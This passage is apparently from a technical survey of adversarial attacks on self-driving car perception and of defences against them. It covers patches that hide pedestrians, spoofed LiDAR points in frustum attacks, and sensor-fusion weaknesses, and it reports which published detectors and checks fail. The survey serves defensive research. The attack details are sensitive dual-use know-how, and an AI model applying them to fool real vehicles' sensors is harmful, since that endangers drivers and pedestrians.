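Both certificates cover only attacks that hide objects. A patch may still make either detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, and neither certificate guarantees an accurately placed box. The vehicle camouflage that caused false braking worked by shifting boxes slightly, so neither certificate would cover it.

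### What a certificate leaves out

PatchCleanser builds its masks for an assumed patch size, and the proof fails if the real patch is larger. Developers can assume a larger patch, but certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch. A sticker takes up roughly the same share of the picture at any distance if the model is a classifier that receives cropped signs, but in a detector that sees the whole frame, the sticker's width in pixels doubles each time the distance halves. A certificate that holds at 20 metres may therefore not hold at 10.

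Masks that cover any small square patch can fail to cover a long, thin strip of the same area. Xiang and colleagues showed that a set of masks in six shapes covers every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. Covering all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 ImageNet images.

The graffiti-like stop-sign attack used several stickers, so a certificate for one patch doesn't cover it. Double masking can handle two patches by hiding two places at a time, but the classifier must then be right under every set of four masks. With 36 masks, that raises the number of predictions to check from 666 to 66,711. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet pictures against two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single patch covering 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any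 image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises the same concern about medical images, where artefacts can be irregular, overlap or appear in several regions.

The DorPatch attack breaks these assumptions by spreading its pattern over many small pieces, optimised to keep working when parts of the image are hidden. No single mask removes all the pieces, so PatchCleanser's masked predictions can agree on a wrong label. In some cases the wrong label even passed the certification check. The theorem still holds, because it covers only patches that fit inside a mask. But agreement between masked predictions is evidence of a safe answer only if the attacker respects that limit, which the system can't verify from the image.

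A mask large enough to hide adversarial clothing would also hide the wearer, and a translucent film on the lens changes every pixel, so no small mask can cover it. The proofs also assume that pixels outside the patch stay unchanged, which is only approximately true of a real object. A bright sticker, for example, might change the camera's exposure and therefore the rest of the image.

A certificate that covers only changes to camera pixels does not limit the effect of false LiDAR points or radar echoes, so a system that combines sensors needs a certificate for the combined model.

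MRCert can certify that a patch hasn't changed the classifier's answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the classifier would have misread the clean sign, the driver gets a wrong answer with a valid certificate. Certified accuracy excludes these cases because developers compute it using the correct labels, which aren't available when the system is in use. Zhou and colleagues note that the risk of certifying a wrong answer grows as clean accuracy falls. This is a drawback of the voting methods, since VOT mislabels more than a quarter of clean ImageNet pictures.

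## Fusing several sensors into one estimate

A sticker that fools a car's camera leaves its LiDAR data almost unchanged. The main argument for sensor fusion as a defence is that an attacker should therefore have to falsify two different physical quantities at the same place and time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state this more exactly in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*: as long as the attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once, some possible fusion algorithm could always use the unaffected sensors to reach the right answer.

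The argument can fail in two ways, and experiments have produced both. One object might deceive all the sensors at once. Or the car's fusion algorithm might not ignore a sensor under attack, because developers usually train fusion models for accuracy on ordinary data, which contains no attacks.

Manufacturers disagree about whether a car needs several kinds of sensor. Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu combine cameras with LiDAR, whereas Tesla relies on cameras and so depends more heavily on the defences described so far.

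### Where the sensors' data meet

To combine a camera with a LiDAR, the software has to know which pixel shows the surface that a given laser pulse hit. It calculates this with a projection:

$$z\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}=K\,(R\,p+t)$$

Here $p$ is the point's position as the LiDAR measures it. The rotation $R$ and the shift $t$ convert it to the camera's coordinates, and $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre. The result is the pixel $(u,v)$ and the point's distance $z$ in front of the camera.

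Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the image centre is at (800, 450). A point 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and half a metre below the camera lands on pixel (900, 475). So does a point 40 metres ahead, 4 metres to the right and 1 metre below. Each pixel therefore corresponds to a line of positions in the world, and some of the attacks below exploit this.

**Early fusion** combines the data before the main detector runs. In one design, an image network labels the pixels, and each LiDAR point takes the label of the pixel it lands on. In another, an image detector draws boxes, and the system searches for objects only among the LiDAR points inside them. If a patch makes the image network miss a pedestrian, the first design mislabels the pedestrian's LiDAR points and the second never searches them, even though the LiDAR measured the person correctly.

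**Feature-level fusion** uses one network to extract features from the image and another to extract them from the point cloud. The model then merges the features, often on a shared map of the scene from above, and a single detector processes the result. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a small example to show how an attack spreads. If $a_j$ are the image features and $b_k$ the LiDAR features, a merged feature is

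$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j+\sum_k v_{ik}\,b_k$$

where $w$ and $v$ are weights that the model learned in training. If a patch changes $a_1$ by $\Delta$, then $c_i$ changes by $w_{i1}\Delta$. One corrupted image feature can therefore alter every merged feature, and the detector has no separate, clean copy of the LiDAR data to fall back on.

**Late fusion** gives each sensor its own detector and merges the lists of objects they produce. Typically, the software projects each LiDAR box into the image and matches it with a camera box if the two overlap enough. A patch can corrupt only the camera's list, so its effect depends on how the system treats an object that appears in only one list. If the system keeps such objects, an attacker has to fool both detectors to hide something but only one to create a false obstacle. If it drops them, the attacker can hide something by fooling one detector but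 has to fool both to create a false obstacle.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, count feature-level fusion as early fusion. A buyer who wants to know how far an attack on one sensor can spread should ask at which step the system combines the data.

### An adversarial object on a car roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) extended the earlier rooftop attack on LiDAR to MMF, a detector that merges camera and LiDAR features. For each of two datasets, they designed one object with an adversarial shape and surface pattern. They used computer graphics to add it to the roofs of cars in recorded scenes, so that it appeared consistently in the image and the point cloud. The tests covered 12,284 vehicles from the public KITTI dataset and 77,818 from the private XENITH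 dataset.

To find the weaker sensor, Tu and colleagues also designed objects using feedback from only one half of the model. These objects were still visible to both sensors. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the object hid the car or created a false one.

| Detector | Feedback used to design the object | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 7.6 | 9.2 |
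| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 28.4 | 49.6 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 34.7 | 49.8 |

Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through the LiDAR, as expected from fusion, but it also gave the attacker an easier route. On XENITH, the best attack on the combined detector worked half the time, compared with a third for the LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI, the two rates were about equal, so fusion didn't improve overall security there.

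These figures probably overstate how often the detector would miss a car completely. Tu and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected only if a predicted box overlapped it by more than 70%, so a box in slightly the wrong place counted as a miss. The simulation also left out shadows and reflections, and nobody built the object. An attacker without data from the target dataset would also do worse. The object designed on KITTI succeeded in 16.9% of attempts on XENITH, and the one designed on XENITH succeeded in 18.2% on KITTI.

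Some of the false cars appeared far from the object because a LiDAR point on a distant surface can project onto or beside the pixels that show the rooftop object. The model then attaches the object's corrupted image features to that distant point. Small timing errors make this more likely. The camera records the whole picture at one instant, but the LiDAR scans continuously, so the car has moved by the time the laser reaches a given direction, and the pixel calculated for that point is slightly wrong.

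### Camera patches against six fused detectors

An attacker may not need to alter the LiDAR data. Cheng and colleagues tested printed-style patches on six leading camera-LiDAR detectors, one with early fusion and five with feature-level fusion. They added the patches to camera images from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, and left the LiDAR data unchanged.

In the first test, the patch was on the object the attacker wanted to hide. In the second, the patch was on the road near a stationary car and was meant to hide everything around it. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the target object for the first test and mean average precision for the second. It includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, for comparison.

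| Detector | Target's score, clean | Patch on target | Precision, clean | Patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
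| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

A patch on the target cut the fused detectors' confidence by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only model. Correct LiDAR data therefore gave the target very little protection. The patch had almost no effect on other objects in the scene.

The patch on the road had almost no effect on four of the fused detectors but made the two BEVFusion models much less accurate. Their average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242 in one and from 0.989 to 0.337 in the other. Both models merge camera and LiDAR features across a whole overhead map, which may let a patch in one part of the image affect the detection of objects elsewhere. If so, a developer could reduce this risk by choosing a different design, although none of the six designs protected an object with a patch on it.

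Cheng and colleagues also made a physical patch and photographed it with three people crossing a closed road. They posed the people to match 30 frames from nuScenes, replaced the front-camera images in those frames with their own photos, and kept the original LiDAR data. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The patch still worked after being printed and photographed, but the camera stood on a tripod and no LiDAR scanned the scene, so the experiment only partly tested the attack on a real car.

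### Why clean training leaves the model exposed

The BEVFusion-PKU result is odd because an attack through the camera lowered the model's score by 47 points in the road test, even though the model performs almost as well on clean data with LiDAR alone. On the standard nuScenes test, its developers reported a mean average precision of 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both sensors, a gain of three points.

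A simplified case shows how training can produce this. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a car by averaging a camera estimate and a LiDAR estimate:

$$\hat d = w\,d_{cam}+(1-w)\,d_{lidar},\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_{lidar}^2}{\sigma_{cam}^2+\sigma_{lidar}^2}$$

The $\sigma$ values are the sensors' typical errors on clean data. If those errors are independent and average to zero, this choice of $w$ gives the most accurate result. With a typical error of 1 metre for the camera and 0.5 metres for the LiDAR, $w$ is 0.2 and the combined error is about 0.45 metres, slightly lower than the LiDAR's own error. But if an attack moves the camera estimate by 20 metres, the combined estimate moves by 4 metres.

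The camera's weight depends on its usual accuracy, not on how far an attacker could shift its estimate. A neural network is far more complicated than an average, but ordinary training similarly teaches it to use any camera feature that helps on clean data. A low weight gives limited protection because patches can produce extremely large feature values, as the PatchGuard experiments showed.

Tests with random noise can hide the camera's vulnerability to adversarial patches. Cheng and colleagues scrambled random pixels in the image and, separately, the positions of random LiDAR points. The detectors lost much more accuracy when the LiDAR data was noisy, which would wrongly suggest that the camera is less important to protect. To find the most vulnerable sensor, an engineer has to attack each one in turn.

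### Camera and radar

Radar produces only sparse points, so models that combine it with a camera tend to depend on the camera even more. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five such models on nuScenes in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). RADIANT and CRN detect objects, and RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth.

They applied eight kinds of image distortion. Some simulated dirt on the lens, some simulated the motion blur that an attacker can cause by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser, and one simulated an extra lens in front of the camera. For radar, they removed points, added false ones or changed the measured distances. They altered one sensor at a time. The table gives mean average precision for the detectors, where higher is better, and average depth error for the others, where lower is better.

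| Model | Camera: clean → strong vertical blur | Radar: clean → 70% of points removed | Radar: clean → distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (precision) | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.370 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN (precision) | 0.473 → 0.354 | 0.575 → 0.559 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| RC-PDA (error) | 0.831 → 2.282 | 0.884 → 0.920 | 0.884 → 1.069 |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.037 → 10.421 | 2.037 → 2.091 | 2.037 → 2.307 |
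| DORN (error) | 2.384 → 10.325 | 2.258 → 2.307 | 2.258 → 2.637 |

(The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests for most models, so only the changes within each test are comparable.)

Blurring the camera image did far more damage than corrupting the radar. Even the weakest vertical blur more than tripled Cam&mmWave's depth error and raised RC-PDA's by about half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models use radar. The detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The models also give little weight to radar points that appear unreliable, but they don't screen camera features in a comparable way.

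The detection results may understate the danger ahead of the car. Under most of the strong distortions, RADIANT and CRN levelled off at about three-quarters of their clean scores. The attacks altered only the front camera's images, but nuScenes cars have six cameras, so much of the remaining score may come from the other five. Scoring objects in front of the car separately would show whether it does.

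None of the distortions came from a search for the worst case. The blur results show how the models cope with a poor image, but a patch designed to fool the models could do more harm. Their resistance to radar attacks is also uncertain, because most false points added at random will match no object in the image, while an attacker could try to place false points where they do match one.

Zhou and colleagues recommend training on attacked inputs, but they ran all five models as their developers had trained them. The study therefore provides no evidence on how much such training would help a camera-radar system.

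### One object that both sensors miss

With late fusion, an attack on the camera doesn't affect the LiDAR detector, which should make the system safer against patches. Cao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat late fusion by fooling both detectors with a single object. They changed the object's shape, which both sensors register.

Cao and colleagues designed a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car with slightly deformed surfaces that made them look worn. They used these objects to attack detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that merge detections using fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera detector and the LiDAR detector both missed the object, in which case no rule for merging their detections could recover it.

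In each of 100 recorded KITTI scenes, at least one of the two detectors found the ordinary version of the object. Both detectors missed the adversarial cone and bench in every scene, and both missed the adversarial toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of detectors. Both missed a cone randomly deformed by a similar amount in only 8% of scenes, so damage from everyday use is unlikely to have the same effect. The attack with the adversarial cone succeeded more than 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

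Three further tests brought the attack closer to a real road.

- **A real LiDAR on a car.** The LiDAR detector missed a 3D-printed adversarial cube in 107 of 108 frames. It found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99.
- **A scale model with both sensors.** On a miniature road, both detectors missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions. At least one of them found an ordinary cone at 19.
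- **A driving simulator.** A car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100.

The results refute the assumption that an attacker can't deceive a camera and a LiDAR together. However, all the objects were small, and no test put a full-size object in front of a moving car with both sensors. The study doesn't show that a change of shape could hide a full-size car. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detectors, though objects designed for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

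Simple defences helped only partly. Cao and colleagues smoothed the camera and LiDAR data, which cut the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of an ordinary cone. For the bench, they retrained the camera detector on adversarial examples, which reduced the rate to 69%. They couldn't retrain Apollo's LiDAR detector because Baidu had not released its training data. They didn't redesign the attack to counter the smoothing, and they note that attackers have bypassed this kind of defence before.

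They also suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car. An attacker would then have to deceive more sensors, but changing an object's shape can affect radar as well. In 2024, another team demonstrated objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

### Fusion as an untested recommendation

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. Only seven, including the three camera-LiDAR studies described above, examined systems that combine sensors. Five of the seven concern detecting objects, and the other two concern how a car works out its own position.

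Researchers recommend fusion much more often than they test it. They proposed it as a defence in 16 of the 48 studies, often after demonstrating an attack on one sensor. Khan and colleagues found no experimental evidence in these studies that fusion would stop the attack. They attribute the lack of evidence partly to a belief that redundancy makes a system secure, and partly to the cost and difficulty of attacking several sensors at the same time. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

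The counts are best treated as approximate, since the review lists the study by Cheng and colleagues as using KITTI when it used nuScenes. But the imbalance is large enough to remain despite a few errors. A developer who reads that fusion mitigates an attack should look for a test of that attack on a fused system similar to their own.

Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on both sensors. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence about fusion because they presented only one example and the detector, PointPillars, uses only LiDAR in its original form. They did not test changing one sensor at a time, so we cannot tell whether the picture affected the result.

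### Training a fused model against attacks

Adversarial training has the best results so far. Tu and colleagues trained MMF against a rooftop object that they kept updating as the model learned. They also tried adding *feature denoising*, extra layers in the image network that average each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the picture so that isolated extreme values have less influence. The table gives results on XENITH as percentages.

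| Defence | Car hidden | False car created | Either | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 11.8 | 49.8 | 84.6 |
| Image compression (JPEG) | 43.2 | 9.5 | 49.6 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.6 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 84.0 |

Adversarial training alone reduced the overall success rate to 15.0%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The full defence nearly stopped the object from hiding cars and lowered average precision on clean data by less than one point. It was much less effective against false cars, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to errors in matching pixels to distant LiDAR points. Training the image network doesn't correct those errors. A better fusion step would have to check whether a pixel and a point plausibly belong to the same surface.

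The result covers one kind of object in one place. Training against a single evolving attack can leave a model vulnerable to attacks that start from a different pattern, as Metzen and colleagues found with patches. A developer should therefore repeat the test with new objects and new starting patterns.

A more general approach is to train the model to cope with the failure of any one sensor. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, corrupted one input at a time and trained on whichever corruption did the most harm. In simplified form, the objective is

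$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x_1,\dots,\tilde x_i,\dots,x_n),\,y)\big]$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the corrupted data from sensor $i$. The model can't reduce this loss by depending entirely on one sensor, because the maximum would then select that sensor. Their method made a camera-LiDAR detector more robust to noise in either input while preserving its accuracy on clean data. However, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the work mainly considered random noise. To defend against patches, developers would have to replace the noise with a search for the most harmful change.

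### Fusion layers that can ignore a sensor

Another option is to change the step that merges the data. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which input disagrees with the rest. The model then leaves that input out when it merges the features. This improved object detection when an attacker had corrupted one input, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

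The method works best with at least three sources of information, because if two sensors disagree, a third reading can support one of them. But an attacker who corrupts two of the three readings can make the correct one look like the outlier.

Zhou and colleagues propose a similar design for cameras and radar. The system would estimate how reliable each sensor is at every moment and set the weights $w_c$ and $w_r$ in the merged features accordingly:

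$$F = w_c F_c + w_r F_r,\qquad w_c+w_r=1$$

The system would lower a sensor's weight when that sensor's data looked uncertain or conflicted with the other's. It could decide which sensor to trust by comparing both with a prediction from earlier frames. The weights could vary across the scene, so a distortion in one corner of the image would not make the system discard the rest. If one sensor failed badly, the system would switch to a detector that barely uses that sensor.

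Nobody has tested this proposal, and it has some difficulties. A model under attack can be confident and wrong, so low uncertainty is poor evidence that a sensor can be trusted. An attacker could also try to make the system distrust the correct sensor. A radar-based fallback is useful only if the car can drive safely on radar alone, or at least slow safely to a stop. Comparing the outputs of separate detectors avoids some of these problems, because the comparison can happen outside the model under attack.

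### A certificate for combined inputs

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends certified defence to models that take several kinds of input. It works much like voting with bands of an image. The defence repeatedly picks a small random sample from each input, such as a few pixels from the camera and a few readings from a depth sensor. The model makes a prediction from each combined sample, and the defence outputs the most common prediction.

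Suppose the inputs contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ elements, the attacker can change $r_1$ and $r_2$ of them, and each sample keeps $k_1$ and $k_2$. The share of samples that contain no altered element is

$$q=\frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}$$

The attacker can influence at most a share $1-q$ of the votes. As with bands, each changed vote can shrink the lead by two votes, so the answer is safe if its lead exceeds a share $2(1-q)$ of the votes.

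For example, suppose each sample keeps 20 pixels and 20 depth readings. If the attacker changes 1% of the pixels and nothing else, $q$ is about 0.82 and the leading answer must be ahead by 36 percentage points. If the attacker also changes 1% of the depth readings, $q$ falls to 0.67 and the required lead rises to 66 points. The certificate therefore remains valid when an attack affects both sensors, provided the changes stay within the stated limits. Like the older smoothing methods, MMCert estimates the vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

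The formula uses the number of altered elements but not their positions. The certificate therefore covers scattered stickers as well as a single patch, but it is no stronger when the changes are confined to one patch. A patch covering 2% of the image would require a lead of about 66 points even if the attacker didn't alter the depth sensor's data.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on finding the road surface from images and depth data, and on recognising emotions from video and sound. A car's main detector has a harder task, and a few dozen pixels and depth readings are unlikely to be enough for it. Larger samples would give the model more information but would also be more likely to contain part of the attack.

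## Checking sensors against each other at run time

A fused model gives the planner one estimate of the scene, which hides any disagreement between the sensors. A cross-sensor check keeps the results from each sensor separate and raises an alarm if they conflict.

A car can have both a fused model and a cross-sensor check. Late fusion already produces a separate list of objects for each sensor, so adding the check takes little extra computation. A car with feature-level fusion needs additional single-sensor detectors for the check.

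### From two lists of objects to an alarm

A check between a camera and a LiDAR can work in six steps.

1. **Detect.** Run one detector on the image and another on the point cloud, with no shared features.
2. **Project.** Convert both results to the same coordinates, usually by projecting each LiDAR box into the image.
3. **Match.** Pair the boxes that overlap by more than a threshold, such as 50%.
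4. **Score.** Measure how badly each object fails to match. A simple score is $s = c\,(1-o)$, where $c$ is the detector's confidence and $o$ is the largest overlap with any box from the other sensor.
5. **Wait.** Raise an alarm only if the score stays high for several frames.
6. **Respond.** Slow down, rely on one sensor or hand control to a person.

Suppose the LiDAR detector reports a van with a confidence of 0.9. The score is 0.9 if the camera's detector finds nothing there, and 0.18 if it draws a box that overlaps the LiDAR box by 80%.

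Small projection errors can cause false mismatches. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by one degree, every object in its image shifts by about 17 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away is about 12 pixels wide, so the two sensors' boxes would not overlap.

### False alarms and the cost of waiting

The check runs on every frame, so even a low false alarm rate produces frequent alarms. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. One false alarm per 10,000 frames is therefore 3.6 false alarms an hour.

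Waiting for the disagreement to last three frames prevents fewer false alarms than it would if each frame's error were independent, because low sun or spray can confuse a camera for seconds at a time. With independent errors, the chance of three false mismatches in a row would be $(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$, which would nearly eliminate false alarms. If each false mismatch instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 3.6 false frames an hour form about 1.8 episodes, a quarter of which last at least three frames. The car still has a false alarm roughly every two hours.

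Waiting for three frames takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres. The car needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, so the wait adds 12% to its stopping distance.

Waiting probably misses few dangerous attacks, because an error has to persist to affect the car. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and maps how sensor errors spread through a vehicle's software. In its analysis, an error must affect several frames to mislead the tracker and be continuous to mislead the module that predicts where other vehicles will go.

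Nearly all alarms will still be false. If a car encountered an attack once in 10,000 hours of driving, the check in this example would raise about 4,500 false alarms for every attack. Emergency braking at every alarm would therefore be a poor response.

### How many faulty sensors a vote can tolerate

Suppose $n$ sensors measure the same quantity and an attacker controls up to $f$ of them. A disagreement can appear only if at least one sensor is uncompromised, so detection requires $n \ge f+1$. A majority vote can identify the right value only if the uncompromised sensors outnumber the compromised ones, which requires $n \ge 2f+1$.

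Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. If only the LiDAR reports a van, either a patch has hidden a real van from the camera or a laser has created a false one in the LiDAR data. Both attacks produce the same pair of reports, so no rule that uses only those reports can tell the attacks apart.

Working sensors never agree exactly, which complicates a majority vote. In 1990, the computer scientist Keith Marzullo addressed this by treating each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most $f$ of the $n$ sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least $n-f$ of the intervals. Marzullo's method returns the smallest interval that covers every point lying in at least that many.

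Suppose a camera places an obstacle at 18 to 24 metres, a radar at 20 to 22 and a spoofed LiDAR at 8 to 9. With $n=3$ and $f=1$, the method looks for points in at least two intervals and returns 20 to 22 metres. Without the radar, it has to accept any point in at least one interval, so it returns 8 to 24 metres. That range contains the true distance but is too wide to be useful.

An attacker can do better with a smaller lie. If the spoofed LiDAR reports 22.5 to 23.5 metres, that range overlaps the camera's interval, and the result stretches to between 20 and 23.5 metres. Marzullo's bounds limit this effect:

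- If $f < n/3$, the result is no wider than the interval of some working sensor. One faulty sensor therefore requires four in total.
- If $f < n/2$, the result is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be the faulty one. One faulty sensor requires three in total.
- If $f \ge n/2$, the result can be arbitrarily wide.

Control theorists later extended this kind of counting to systems that change over time. For a linear system without noise, software can recover the true state when $f$ of the $n$ sensors are attacked, as long as every group of $n-2f$ sensors would be enough on its own to determine the state. A model of how objects move can therefore supply some of the information that a single set of readings lacks.

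All these bounds count sensors that can fail independently. Three cameras facing the same adversarial patch may fail together, so against that attack they count as closer to one sensor than to three. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024), in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, recommend grouping sensors that one attacker could compromise together, such as those of the same kind, in the same place or with the same operating system. A designer can then apply the bounds to the number of groups instead of the number of sensors.

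### Camera-LiDAR checks in practice

LIFE, a published check for cars with stereo cameras and a LiDAR, makes three comparisons. It matches camera and LiDAR detections in the image. It uses the stereo cameras to compute the depth of selected points and looks for LiDAR points at the same positions. It also uses trained models to predict each sensor's data and compares the predictions with the actual readings.

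LIFE's developers tested it on *naive* spoofing, in which the attacker adds LiDAR points without considering what the camera sees. This attack is easy to catch. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that naive spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fused detectors, even without a separate check. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false when there was no attack.

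Other checks use the geometry of laser light. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to pass through it. ShadowCatcher examines the region behind an object, which should be empty because a solid object blocks the laser. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt ShadowCatcher, it wrongly rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects, depending on the detector. They think its published results were better partly because the original tests used the objects' true bounding boxes instead of a detector's imperfect ones. They had no source code to work from, so their version may also differ from the original. A buyer should still ask whether a check's false-alarm rate was measured on real detector output.

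*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) combines a monitor for unequal information between sensors with a method that matches whole tracks from the camera and LiDAR. It reports a significant drop in attack success. The thesis *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) proposes a framework that also identifies which sensor is under optical attack.

A check can also compare sensors of the same kind. The classifier in *AD$^2$* takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and learns to recognise combinations that don't fit together. It needs no LiDAR, but it learns from labelled examples, so it may miss unfamiliar attacks.

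### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues showed that spoofed LiDAR points can agree with an unaltered camera image. The box around a car in the image gives its direction but not its distance, so it corresponds to a *frustum*, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. If an attacker creates LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum, a check that compares boxes in the image finds a match because the camera does show a car in that direction.

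Suppose a car is 20 metres away, but the LiDAR detector places a car of the same size at distance $d$. The projected box shrinks by a factor of $20/d$ in both height and width. If the two boxes share a centre, their overlap is $(20/d)^2$, which stays above 50% until $d$ passes 28 metres. The check can therefore accept an object placed 8 metres from its true position.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, three using only LiDAR and four using both LiDAR and cameras. Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away could be used to create a false object. At 35 metres, the attacker could also hide about half the real cars from every detector except EPNET. These figures count a car as vulnerable if at least one of many attack settings worked, so they overstate the success of an attacker who has to choose a setting in advance. But the attacker didn't need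 to know which detector the targeted vehicle used.

The existing checks offered little protection. CARLO missed 92% to 100% of successful attacks, because a real car in front blocks the pulses that would otherwise pass through the false one. ShadowCatcher missed 58% to 91% of them. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but they explain why each of its comparisons should fail, and LIFE's developers had already listed false points behind or close to real objects as a weakness.

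Requiring consistency over time did not stop the attack either. In one simulated case, the tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and produced a track of a car accelerating towards the victim, with a collision predicted about a second later. In another case, one second of spoofing made a car ahead seem to pull away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up behind it. In a separate simulation with Baidu Apollo, the victim's car made an emergency stop in its lane.

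The physical evidence is more limited, because the team created moving clusters of false points on a real LiDAR but kept the victim and the spoofing device stationary. Nobody had fully demonstrated the aiming needed to attack a moving car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also note that newer LiDARs are harder to spoof, especially at close range. They consider a false object at medium range more practical, since the car's prediction software can predict a collision from the object's apparent movement.

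### Does the object move like its label?

Some checks need no second sensor. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's movement fits the label the camera's detector gave it.

PercepGuard takes the centre, height and width of the object's box in each frame. A recurrent neural network uses them to update a summary of the object's track, then predicts a class from that summary alone. If the detector's label is "person" but the track looks like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't depend on recognising a patch.

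Its accuracy leveled off at five frames. Man and colleagues equate this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their videos had only five frames a second, so the tracks covered nearly a second of movement. A developer should retest it at the camera's real frame rate.

Man and colleagues simulated patches that made a detector label cars as people, using street videos from the BDD100K dataset. The images were 416 pixels wide. The table gives the percentage of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard detected.

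| Attacker | 20-pixel patch | 40-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of PercepGuard | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 98.7 | 90.3 | 85.7 |

The adaptive attacker also tried to make the box tall and narrow, like a person's. If two cars travel at the same speed, the box of the car in front hardly moves in the image, much like the box of a person seen from a stationary car, so changing its shape may be enough to fool the check.

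Adding the car's own speed helps resolve this ambiguity, because no pedestrian can keep pace with a car travelling at 30 mph. Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard the car's speed and the object's relative speed, then tested it in a driving simulator with a 60-pixel patch.

| Sensors the adaptive attacker controls | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9 |
| Camera and vehicle speed sensor | 85.3 |
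| All three | 72.7 |

The vehicle speed sensor matters more than the LiDAR here, and an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the car to attack it. However, detection rose from 85.7% on real street videos without speed data to 99.4% on simulated videos with it, so the improvement can't be attributed to speed data alone. When the attacker could alter over half the image, for example with a powerful projector, detection fell to 42.4% on the street videos without speed data but was 96.9% in the simulator with it.

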